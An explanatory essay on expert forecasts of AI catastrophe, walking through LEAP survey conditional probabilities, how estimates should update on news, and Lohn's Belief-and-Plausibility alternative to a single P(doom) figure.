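LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, collected conditional forecasts that make later revisions checkable. AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 in the survey's slow scenario, and it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

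| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one of this scale occurred.

The table limits how much news about speed alone should change an estimate. If an expert with these numbers moves 20 points of probability from slow progress to rapid, perhaps after reading METR's November report, her risk by 2100 should rise by

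0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 points.

Even if she went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress, her risk estimate would rise by only eight points. If it rises by 20, she has changed her mind about how dangerous advanced AI is, and not only about when it will arrive. A full check would also need each expert's own probability for each scenario. The panel's earlier answer of 23% for rapid progress can't be used for this, because it is a forecast of a share of votes.

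The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's median is lower, even assuming rapid progress. But LEAP recruited different people, so the difference may have nothing to do with anyone changing their mind.

The survey also covered smaller disasters, after which people could still score the forecasts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. A forecaster who already expects such an event should revise her estimate of a later catastrophe only modestly when it happens. Suppose she agrees with the median expert's 62%, puts the risk of a later catastrophe at 5%, and thinks a catastrophe could come only after a smaller disaster. Learning that the smaller one will happen by 2050 raises her estimate to 5 / 0.62, or about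 8%. A smaller disaster in the next few years could justify a bigger rise, because the experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance of one by 2031.

### The case against a single probability

Some risk analysts think forecasters should stop summarising this kind of risk in one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that probability suits randomness, whereas most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. From the visible sides, we might put the probability of a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so what he calls the Belief is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two measures our ignorance about the hidden sides.

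For AI risk, he would have each expert divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. He then calculates probability as

evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against).

An expert who assigns 25% for catastrophe, 75% against and nothing to ignorance gives it a probability of 25%, and so does one who assigns 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% to ignorance. Lohn shows that the two sides in the 2023 study could agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and still differ 250-fold in their probabilities, only because the sceptics saw much more evidence against it.

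If the second expert finds another 0.1% of evidence for catastrophe, her probability rises from 25% to 40%, while the same discovery would barely change the first expert's. Large revisions may therefore come from someone who knows very little and is handling each new fact correctly. An expert could also go from knowing almost nothing to knowing everything relevant and stay at 25% throughout, so an unchanged estimate doesn't show that she has learned nothing.

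Probability can already express some of this. An expert who knows very little should expect her estimate to move a lot as evidence comes in, and her conditional forecasts will show that. Lohn's formula is also only one way to treat ignorance. If we instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the second expert's probability is about 50% rather than 25%.

He also acknowledges that different rules for combining experts' answers can give very different results. If two experts assign 15% and 20% of their belief to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Plausibility of 4% and another gives 32%. He adds that people have less practice at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, so their answers may be less accurate.

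He proposes that surveys keep asking for the probability of catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it. If a survey repeated all three questions each year, readers could tell whether an expert who stayed at 25% had learned nothing or had learned a lot on both sides.
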